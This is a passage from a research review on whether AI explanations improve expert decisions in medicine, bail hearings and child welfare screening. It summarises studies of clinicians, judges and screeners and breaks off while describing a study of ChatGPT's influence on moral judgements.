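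Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. Both rates depended heavily on what the physicians thought of the sources:

| What the physician did | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
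|---|---|---|
| Gave up a wrong answer for CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians were very good at resisting wrong answers whose sources looked weak. But in almost half of the cases where they were right and CORA was wrong, they thought a source supported CORA's answer, and they usually accepted it. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without supporting the answer.

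These figures don't show that the sources caused the switching. Physicians judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answers may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's. The wrong answers that looked well supported may have been the most plausible ones, and might have persuaded people even without sources. No group saw the answers alone, and the 35% comes from only 23 decisions. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but physicians would still have to catch the rest.

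*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) did include a group that saw the advice with little or no explanation. In the study, 101 American radiologists assessed 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with at most a very brief explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

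Radiologists who read the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a brief output with little more than a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the model was right. The comparison with a ranked list of diagnoses supports this. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when it came with reasoning, but in at least 63.3% when it topped the list. With the brief output, however, they did so in 25.0% or 30.6% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. The reasoning therefore did not help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses any better than the brief output did, but it seems to have made them more willing to accept right ones.

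Some of the gain also came from better advice. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it got 80% of the cases right instead of 75%, which is one more case out of 20. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for correctness. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the output was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant.

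Doctors who give the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have reached it on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians made the AI's mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see its suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant. Some of the radiologists would probably have made GPT-4's mistakes without it.

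Fluent explanations can also persuade clinicians despite containing mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations had significant errors.

### Earlier experiments with lists and heatmaps

Before language models could explain their outputs in prose, researchers mostly tested feature attributions, which show what most influenced an output, either as a list of facts or as a heatmap coloured over an image. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient, and these ratings gave every choice a score of 0, 0.5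 or 1. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong.

The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.384 with right advice, which was not a significant improvement. With wrong advice, their scores depended on the explanation as follows:

| Explanation given with the wrong advice | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.298 |
| A placebo: the advice was "based on" the patient's diagnostic codes | 0.311 |
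| Four facts about the patient that influenced the advice | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules that applied to the patient | 0.327 |

This study shows that a feature attribution did not protect clinicians from bad advice. Researchers often cite it as evidence that explanations can make clinicians' decisions worse, but it is much weaker evidence that the attribution itself did harm. Clinicians who saw wrong advice with a list of facts scored significantly lower than when they had no advice (0.262 against 0.357). But most of that drop also occurred when the wrong advice came without an explanation, and the differences between the four kinds of wrong advice were not significant.

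*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) studied a task without an agreed right answer. In it, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluids and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) in 16 cases of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). In some cases, the doctors had no additional information. In others, they saw what colleagues had prescribed, an AI's recommendation, or that recommendation with a feature attribution.

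The AI's advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed without it, and by 85 when the advice came with the feature attribution. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with or without the attribution. Doctors also spent about as long on each case either way, so perhaps many of them hardly looked at the attribution. Some commented that the facts it listed made no physiological sense.

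The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and these ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of asking clinicians whether an explanation helped. This caution is sensible, but a doctor who used an explanation to reject a bad dose would rate it as useful and follow the advice less. If some doctors used explanations to accept advice and others to reject it, their ratings might not predict how closely they followed the advice, even if everyone answered accurately.

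*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) suggests the opposite. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days when they saw an AI's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation, which compared the image with parts of images from the AI's training. The last improvement was not significant, nor were the changes in trust and reliance. But the clinicians who said the explanations had helped them were mostly the ones whose estimates had improved. Both this result and that of Nagendran and colleagues can be right, because this study compared clinicians' ratings of the explanations with accuracy, while Nagendran and colleagues compared ratings with adherence. With only ten participants, however, one or two unusual people could have produced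 the correlation.

The averages also hid large differences between these ten participants. One agreed with the AI on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians recognize a biased AI in a 2023 *JAMA* trial. Malcom and Smith describe the trial in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, written for the University of Michigan, where Jabbour's team works. The 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the trial diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 participants saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not.

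The clinicians' accuracy on their own was about 73%. A reasonably accurate AI raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not restore it. The heatmap for such a model might highlight areas of low bone density, a sign of old age that is irrelevant to pneumonia. To see the problem, a clinician had to know what the highlighting meant, recognise that the highlighted areas were bone, and infer that the model was using the patient's age.

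This is the closest clinical equivalent to the triage agent that favours married patients, although marital status on a list would be easier to spot than bone density on an X-ray.

### Where explanations improved accuracy

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with heatmaps. In a Siemens factory, 48 workers each checked 200 pictures of electronic products for missing, wrong or faulty components. All saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and some also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All saw an AI's score, and some also saw a heatmap.

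Balanced accuracy, which gives normal and abnormal images equal weight, rose by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers (from 88.6% to 96.3%) and by 4.7 among the radiologists (from 79.1% to 83.8%). The gains came about in different ways, as the table shows. The table also includes the results of Spitzer and colleagues, where "without" means the brief output and "with" means the step-by-step reasoning.

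| Participants | Followed right advice, without → with | Overruled wrong advice, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers (Senoner and colleagues) | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Radiologists, heatmaps (Senoner and colleagues) | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Radiologists, written reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | 81.2–90.1% → 90.8–94.0% | 69.4–75.0% → 69.6% |

Only the factory workers got better at both accepting the AI's correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice. The radiologists with heatmaps followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy rose because the AI was usually right.

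The heatmap gave the workers nearly everything they needed to confirm or reject the AI's score, because a missing component is plainly visible once someone knows where to look, and they had a picture of a faultless product for comparison. A radiologist has no picture of the same lung in good health, and the heatmap does not help her decide whether a shadow in the highlighted area is a lesion.

Clinicians can become more accurate by agreeing with an AI more often, even if they get no better at telling its good advice from its bad. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI's advice. In the 1,384 cases where the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer only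 139 times. In the 569 cases where the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, they switched 82 times. The net gain was 57 correct answers in more than 5,000 cases, or about 1 percentage point. If they had followed the AI in every disagreement, they would have gained 815. An explanation that only made these dermatologists follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, but they would also have missed more of its mistakes.

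Other experts defer to AI advice much more easily. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. An explanation that increased compliance would be dangerous with readers like these, though it could help in another hospital department.

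This also makes it hard to learn much from the number of successful studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found better diagnostic performance in 23 of the 34 studies that measured it. But many of the studies compared clinicians' performance before and after they received AI help. In one, neurosurgeons improved from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI that also gave explanations, and the advice alone might have produced that improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, so clinicians had no bad advice to detect. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, cites a study that used both correct and incorrect recommendations, in which explanations helped clinicians respond correctly overall.

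### The cost of checking

One account attributes these mixed results to the effort of checking the AI's advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of doing a task themselves against those of relying on the AI. They tested this by having lay people find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people and AI do better together only if they let people verify the AI's answer. They think that for most tasks, no explanation can make verification easy.

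An invented example shows how the time spent checking compares with the value of avoiding errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of ten, a doctor needs 5 minutes to work through a case herself, and she would give 30 minutes to avoid one uncorrected error. Assume also that she is always right when she does the work herself, and that checking never leads her to reject good advice.

| What the doctor does | Average cost per case |
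|---|---|
| Trusts the AI | 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes |
| Redoes every case | 5 minutes |
| Spends 4 minutes on a check that catches every error | 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.5 minutes |
| Spends 1 minute on a check that catches every error | 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 minutes |
| Spends 1 minute on a check that catches half of the errors | 1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.75 minutes |

Without an explanation, it makes sense for a clinician to trust the AI. This is still true with a long explanation, even one that would reveal every mistake. With a short explanation, checking the advice is better than trusting it, but only slightly better if the explanation reveals only half of the mistakes.

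The factory experiment fits this account well. Heatmaps let workers check pictures more accurately in the same time, about five seconds each. The account also explains why the intensive care doctors got so little from a feature attribution. A doctor who learns that blood pressure influenced the recommended dose still has to work out what the dose should be. Research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise found that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to check.

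The results of the study of biased models are harder to explain by the effort of checking. Looking at a heatmap takes a few seconds, and a clinician who sees that it highlights bone has good reason to be suspicious of the model. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what the heatmap shows. The check was easy only for someone who already knew how to do it, so training might help more than a better heatmap.

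Chanda and colleagues' results raise a more serious difficulty. Their physicians had to judge every source, with the relevant sentences highlighted, so they did the checking whether or not it was worth their time. They still often thought that a source supported a wrong answer. They could easily find a passage that seemed to agree with the answer, but verifying an answer requires more than that. Fok and Weld's version of the account handles this better than one based on effort alone, because it depends on whether the explanation actually lets people verify the answer.

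The account therefore explains fairly well why many explanations fail, but it is less useful for predicting which will succeed, because researchers usually learn whether a check is reliable only after seeing people use it. The maze experiments varied the effort of checking while keeping everything else the same, but none of these clinical studies did. A hospital could run such a test with CORA by showing some physicians the one sentence that settles the question and others the whole chapter.

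### Checking a moral judgement

Clinicians can check some parts of a moral recommendation as they would check a diagnosis. Suppose an agent recommends giving the last bed to the younger patient because she will leave a week sooner, freeing it for someone else. The doctor can look up how the agent estimated the length of stay, and can phone to ask whether the hospital expects more patients next week. If it doesn't, the agent's reason is much weaker.

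She can also check a cited guideline, although she could easily make the dermatologists' mistake here too. A passage that allows age to decide between patients with equal chances is about the right subject, but it supports the recommendation only if these patients' chances are equal and she works under those guidelines rather than, say, the German rule that excluded age.

Once the doctor has checked the facts and the guidelines, she still has to decide whether a week's difference is a good enough reason to deny someone the bed. The explanation cannot show her this the way a heatmap shows a missing component. She has to weigh the reasons herself, as she would have done without the agent. If checking takes as much work as deciding, the account predicts that a busy doctor will either trust the agent or ignore it.

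Counterfactual explanations can help people test moral judgements by comparing cases. The agent could tell the doctor that it would make the same recommendation if the difference were a single day. If she finds that absurd, she has found, within seconds, a reason to reject the rule behind the advice. But the test shows whether the agent's answer fits her convictions, and a colleague with different convictions might not find the same answer absurd. The rule may also be a bad one even if she is content with the agent's answers in every case she tries.

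None of these experiments tested clinicians on a choice of this kind. The sepsis study is the closest because experts disagree about the right doses, but their disagreement is about what will help the patient, not about whose claim is stronger.

### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians nevertheless say that explanations matter to them. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 68 clinicians, who each read one of three scenarios and rated statements about explainability, trust and responsibility from 1 to 5. In one, an AI recommended an intensive care treatment that departed from the guidelines. In another, a doctor, a cancer patient and an AI decided on treatment together. In the third, an emergency triage team had to decide quickly and disagreed with the AI.

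Explainability averaged 3.92 for triage, compared with 4.47 for the intensive care scenario and 4.54 for the cancer scenario. Time pressure may explain the lower triage score, since the triage professionals in the Dutch study hardly used explanations while patients were waiting. But the scenarios also differed in other ways, each group had fewer than 25 people, and the statements that made up the score did not measure one thing very consistently. The triage score was still high, and when Moldt and colleagues asked more directly about time pressure, clinicians in the triage group tended to disagree that trust should then come before explainability (2.48 out of 5). They may want explanations to be available even if they wouldn't stop to read them.

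*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They wanted explanations mainly for complex or unfamiliar cases, and some thought junior staff needed them more. Explanations helped the clinicians start trusting a tool, but mattered less as they got used to it and learned how well it worked. One nurse thought that assigning a patient to a bed needed less explanation than diagnosing pneumonia, but was talking about routine planning, where the only question is when a bed will be free. When two patients need the same bed, the doctor has much more reason to ask why the agent prefers one of them.

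In a study of HIV care, *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinicians wanted to know why an AI had flagged a patient as high risk so that they could decide whether to act on the warning. They assessed the AI against their own clinical judgement and expected it to earn their trust gradually.

Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to what improves their decisions. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations presented as decision trees, flowcharts, tables and highlighted text with 22 general practitioners. The doctors trusted and preferred highlighted text most, found decision trees the least demanding, and took longest with flowcharts. Their diagnoses were equally accurate with all four formats. However, they were right in more than 95% of cases even when the AI was less reliable, so there was little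 room for any format to improve accuracy.

The clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed also wanted explanations to be plausible. They did not much mind when two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was right. That makes sense if they use the reasons as hints about what to examine in the patient, but it is a problem if they hope to catch the model's mistakes, because two conflicting explanations of what influenced the model most cannot both be faithful. All the alerts in the interviews were right, so the clinicians did not have to work out which explanations were unfaithful.

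*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to give plausible explanations for the insulin doses it recommends. It explains each dose with a feature attribution, which the researchers adjusted until three medical experts agreed that the explanations made medical sense. With the system's help, junior clinicians chose doses more accurately, senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, and both groups felt more confident. But the researchers adjusted only the explanations, not the model that recommends the doses. If that model relied on something medically absurd, the adjustments might remove the absurdity from the explanation, and with it the clearest sign that the dose was wrong.

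## What do judges and child welfare workers make of explanations?

In most of the clinical experiments, researchers could check a decision against a known answer. Bail decisions can't always be checked this way, because when a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. The judge also has to decide how much risk to the public justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. Child welfare workers similarly have to make both a forecast and a moral choice when they decide which families to investigate. Both groups use risk scores, and researchers have shown them explanations of those scores.

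### How a risk score enters a bail decision

Courts in several US states use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to score defendants awaiting trial. The PSA uses the defendant's age, the charge, and seven facts about the person's record, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. It gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing a court date, and flags a high risk of violence. A table then converts the scores into a recommendation, which can range from release without conditions to detention. The judge does not have to follow it.

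Local courts, prosecutors and public defenders fill in the table together, so defendants with the same scores may get different recommendations in different places. A forecast alone can't determine what the table should recommend. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 20% risk of a new arrest. If the judge releases them all, police will arrest about 20 of them again. If she detains them all, she prevents those arrests but also jails about 80 people who would not have been arrested again. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, a strict judge and a lenient one may simply prefer different errors.

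Another principle is that a court should judge people on their own conduct, but a score depends on how other people with similar records behaved. The PSA counts things the defendant did, such as missing a hearing, but it also counts facts that aren't conduct, such as being 20.

### Eight judges and a hypothetical past

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) studied how judges respond to counterfactual explanations in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* The eight participants were sitting judges from two states who already used the PSA and had spent an average of 16 years on the bench. In video calls of about an hour, they thought aloud as they decided whether to release invented defendants modelled on real cases. For each defendant, they saw the PSA's recommendation and made a decision, then saw a counterfactual explanation and could change that decision.

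Suppose Tom Reed, aged 23, faces a shoplifting charge. He has missed two hearings in the past two years and once served a jail sentence. The recommendation is to release him and have him report in person every two weeks. The changes in this table come from the study's sample explanation, for a defendant with a similar record:

| If this were different | The recommendation would be |
|---|---|
| He had missed only one recent hearing | Release, with one phone call a month |
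| He had never received a jail or prison sentence | Release, with one meeting a month |
| He were 21 or 22 | Release, with electronic monitoring or home detention |
| He had already had another charge pending | No release |

The judge could use this in at least two ways. If Tom's lawyer shows that Tom missed one hearing because he was in hospital, she may decide not to count it, and the first row gives her the recommendation without it. The third row might make her wonder whether a birthday should make the difference between home detention and a fortnightly meeting.

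At first, all eight judges took the hypothetical changes for real ones. Looking at a row like the first, one remarked, "I see that he's only got one failure to appear." Others could not understand how the same defendant's record had both improved and worsened, or wanted to know what the pending charge was. A judge who misread the last row this way might keep Tom in jail because of a charge that didn't exist.

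When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges stopped considering the explanations. One judge expected to keep the same decision and "even be more firmly convinced I was right." The last four judges received more training, in a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. They could summarise the explanations correctly but still behaved like the first four.

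Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Lawyers often reason about counterfactuals, such as whether a victim would still have been hurt if the defendant had been more careful, but these concern what the defendant did in the case at hand. The PSA's counterfactuals change the defendant's past, so judges see them as describing a different defendant.

The judges were right that a hypothetical charge is no evidence against anyone, but the explanation was evidence about the tool. It mattered to the extent that they relied on the tool. Several said they mostly looked at the charge and the record. If so, they had little reason to care how easily the recommendation would change. But one of them also followed the PSA when its scores were very high or very low, and another tended to follow it for consistency when it differed only slightly from their own view.

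Only that second judge could imagine using the explanations. If one small change moved the recommendation several steps, the judge would question "the underlying math." The judge also saw a use for them in a live hearing, where lawyers, who were absent from the study, could explain an old missed court date and the judge could see how much it had affected the recommendation.

The study shows that experienced judges who pass a comprehension test can still misread a counterfactual explanation when considering a case. But it tested only eight judges and one way of displaying the explanations, which is too little to show that counterfactuals cannot work in court. Thinking aloud also reveals only the influences that people notice, and judges may not like to admit that a score sways them.

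### What lay people did with similar explanations

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, gave a related task to 559 online participants in the United States. Participants read the profiles of 30 real defendants and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each defendant was to commit another crime before trial. One group saw only the profiles, and another also saw a model's risk score. Four more groups saw the score with a different explanation for each group, either a counterfactual or a feature attribution, in a fuller or shorter version.

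The researchers graded each forecast as 1 minus the squared error. If someone puts the risk at 70% and the defendant reoffends, the error is 0.3 and the grade is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The model averaged 0.80. People who saw its risk score without an explanation averaged 0.76, and the four groups with explanations averaged between 0.74 and 0.76. None of the explanations significantly improved people's forecasts compared with showing the risk score alone.

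The fuller counterfactuals did help people forecast better in the cases that the model got wrong. But this group was no more accurate overall, so its members may simply have followed the model less, whether it was right or wrong. The fuller feature attributions helped people judge how fair the model was between Black and white defendants. Ibrahim and colleagues ran many such comparisons, so a few of the positive results may be due to chance.

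Some lay participants used counterfactuals in a way the judges would not. One lowered the risk rating when a defendant was close to the age at which the model's score would have dropped. Others found the counterfactuals irrelevant, and one complained that they did not explain "why it decided the way it did."

The difference may come from the judges' legal training, but the two groups also had different tasks. The online participants only had to make a forecast, and knowing how the model would score a slightly older person is useful for that. The judges had to decide what to do with a defendant. Researchers could separate the effects of training and task by asking judges for forecasts and lay people for release decisions.

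Lay people also cared about more than accuracy. One participant assumed the algorithm reflected society's racism, so they lowered its scores for Black defendants. In every group, participants lowered the algorithm's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones.

### How much the scores change rulings

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the first randomised field trial of the PSA, with 1,891 cases, rulings made with the tool matched its recommendations 70% of the time but were no better than rulings made without it at identifying which defendants would reoffend. Grimon and Mills (2025) note in *Better Together?* that this trial evaluated only one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges in general. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending,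 but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

The review covers how well the tools predict, how they compare with judges, and what happens when judges receive their advice. It does not separately examine what explanations add, and it describes research on why judges override the advice as still in its early stages. But a lack of transparency is probably not the main reason judges override it. Most of the tools in use are simple statistical formulas, and the PSA converts nine facts into scores using whole-number weights. Judges who can see all nine facts still often override the recommendation.

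Judges in Virginia received risk scores for people convicted of felonies, and higher scores led to longer sentences. But as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts, the judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many people also think it makes an offender less to blame. A judge might therefore fully accept a feature attribution that faithfully listed "aged 19" as raising the risk, and still treat the defendant's age as a reason for a shorter sentence.

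According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Virginia's judges also departed from the scores in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences, which may reflect bias. In another study, of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of future misconduct.

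There is also reason to doubt that judges treat every defendant as an individual. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) trained a separate model on each judge's past decisions and found that small formulas could generally reproduce them. The formulas sometimes differed so much between judges that similar defendants received unequal treatment. A formula that predicts a judge's rulings need not describe how she thinks, since she may consider the whole story and still usually reach the decision the formula predicts. But a judge who rejects the PSA because it reduces people to a few facts should at least consider whether her own decisions also depend on only a few.

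### Screening calls about children

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a worker who takes a call about possible abuse or neglect gathers the family's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since 2016. The tool scores the risk that the county will later place a child in foster care from 1 to 20. The worker recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or more, the supervisor has to go through an override process to decide against investigating, so following a high score is also easier to defend if something goes wrong.

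The score was easy to misread in the version of the tool that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) analysed. That version scored every child connected with a call but showed the worker only the highest score, so a high score could come from a sibling rather than the child the caller was worried about.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors there for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. After about five years, the tool still caused tension for many of them. How much they relied on it depended on what they knew about a family that the model did not, what they believed it could do, and how much pressure they felt from the organisation. They also knew that the tool predicts placement in foster care, perhaps many months away, while a screener has to decide whether today's allegation calls for a visit.

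Workers also objected to particular facts. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), a study of the county's decisions, one worker dismissed a ten-year-old prison record because it had "nothing to do with what's going on today." The workers' decisions had smaller racial disparities than the tool's scores alone would have produced, whether or not the workers intended this.

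Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) built explanations for a similar score in a Colorado county and describe them in *Sibyl*. They first watched three teams of screeners use the score without explanations on past cases. The teams often disregarded the score when it conflicted with their intuition. One team said they did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.

The researchers then designed five displays. Screeners rejected one that showed similar past cases, because their profession discourages making decisions about one family based on its resemblance to another. They also worried about a "sandbox" that let them change facts and watch the score move, fearing that people would read it as advice on what to change in a family, although the model had learned only which facts tend to occur together, not what causes what. The judges had made a different mistake with the same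 type of explanation, taking hypothetical facts for real ones.

Thirteen screeners tested the remaining displays on up to seven cases each, as not all finished. They called a feature attribution helpful in 91.8% of their case analyses, compared with 16.4% for the sandbox. The attribution listed "risk factors" and "protective factors," the terms screeners already used when they discussed a case. Twelve people without child welfare experience called it helpful almost as often (90.7%), but they said the model had affected their decision "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One of them admitted to deferring completely to the model because the case description made no sense to them.

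The screeners may have trusted the model more because it agreed with them than because it gave them insight. When they explained why they trusted it in a particular case, their most common reason was that the score matched their own intuition. Zytek and colleagues combined real allegations with invented family data, so the cases had no real outcomes that could show whether the attributions improved decisions.

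The attributions did reveal some strange considerations. One screener noticed that missing birth dates for two parents counted as protective and could not imagine why. If the model really used this, it was worth investigating. But the screeners had five to ten minutes per case, and when they thought a score was wrong, they tended to ignore it and did not try to correct the model. They also wanted explanations about the family rather than the model, in language like their own. A display designed that way could hide oddities like the missing birth dates, as the adjusted insulin explanations might.

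### What a score can do without being followed

The strongest recent evidence comes from a trial by Grimon and Mills, which gave screening teams access to a risk score for a random subset of 4,681 reports. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years. Teams consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where they could. Children in the cases where teams had access later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency did not investigate more families overall.

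The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them effort in searching a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed since. Grimon and Mills think the workers may have considered where a visit would do the most good rather than which child was at greatest risk. A child may have a very high score because of a long history that the agency already knows about, and another visit may add nothing. In the researchers' simulations, workers with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have alone.

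The trial varied access to the tool, not whether it came with an explanation. Even so, its results make low compliance look less like a failure, because the children might have been worse off if explanations had led these teams to follow the score more closely.

Language models could do more of the reading of a family's history, but they may miss the parts that matter. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested them on documents from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. If a model cited case notes to explain its conclusion, the explanation might look well documented but rely on the wrong notes.

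### When an accurate reason is the wrong reason

Judges and child welfare workers both ask whether the facts a tool uses should count in the decision at all. A parent's prison sentence from ten years ago may well improve the tool's forecast. The worker who dismissed it may have thought that it had no bearing on the child's safety now, or that a parent should not have to answer for it forever. Data could refute the first view, which is partly factual, but not the second.

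The objection may also go too far. An investigation is meant to protect a child, not to punish a parent, so a fact that would be unfair grounds for punishment may be a good reason to investigate. Bail is a harder case. Its official purpose is also preventive, but a defendant who spends months in jail because people his age are often rearrested suffers greatly for what others did.

Legitimacy also concerns what the tool predicts. New arrests depend partly on where police patrol, and foster care placements depend partly on the agency's own past decisions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that choosing an outcome to predict is a normative judgment. A feature attribution can show a screener that earlier reports to the agency raised a family's score, but not whether future foster care placement was the right outcome to predict.

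A worker who objects to a particular fact, such as an old prison sentence, could use a counterfactual to see what the score would be without it. Neither the judges nor the screeners used counterfactuals much, but the judges were given a list of changes chosen by someone else. Yacoby and colleagues suggest letting judges ask about specific changes themselves. A judge who had just heard why Tom missed his hearing could then ask what the PSA would recommend if the missed hearing weren't counted.

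## Do an AI's reasons make people deliberate, or do they persuade?

Designers hope that an AI's explanations will prompt experts to weigh reasons more often, the way a judge does when deciding that a defendant's youth should not count against him. A doctor who reads why an AI would give the last bed to the younger patient might accept or reject the argument on its merits. But she might also accept it because it is well written, because she thinks machines are impartial, or because it lets her stop agonising over the choice.

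### What would tell them apart

If an AI's reasons help people deliberate, good reasons should move them more than bad ones, whereas reasons that merely persuade only need to sound right. An experiment that only compares advice with and without reasons cannot show which is happening, because good reasons and bad but plausible ones might both move people more than no reasons at all.

Researchers therefore need to vary the quality of the argument. They can't grade arguments by their conclusions when people disagree about who should get the bed, but an argument can also fail in ways that both sides would recognise. Suppose the agent recommends the younger patient because she will leave a week sooner and free the bed for someone else, while the doctor's screen shows that four more beds will open tomorrow. The argument has then lost most of its force, whatever the doctor thinks about age. The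 two hypotheses predict different results:

| What the doctor sees | If reasons help her deliberate | If reasons merely persuade |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation alone | Little change | Little change |
| The recommendation with an argument that fits the facts | More change | More change |
| The recommendation with an equally long argument that the facts undercut | Little change | More change |

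### Advice with and without an argument

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested 1,269 lay people from an American online panel. Participants considered a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before judging whether pushing the stranger would be right, they read advice written by ChatGPT. Some saw several sentences of argument, and others saw only the recommendation. The study attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor".

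| Adviser and form of advice | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

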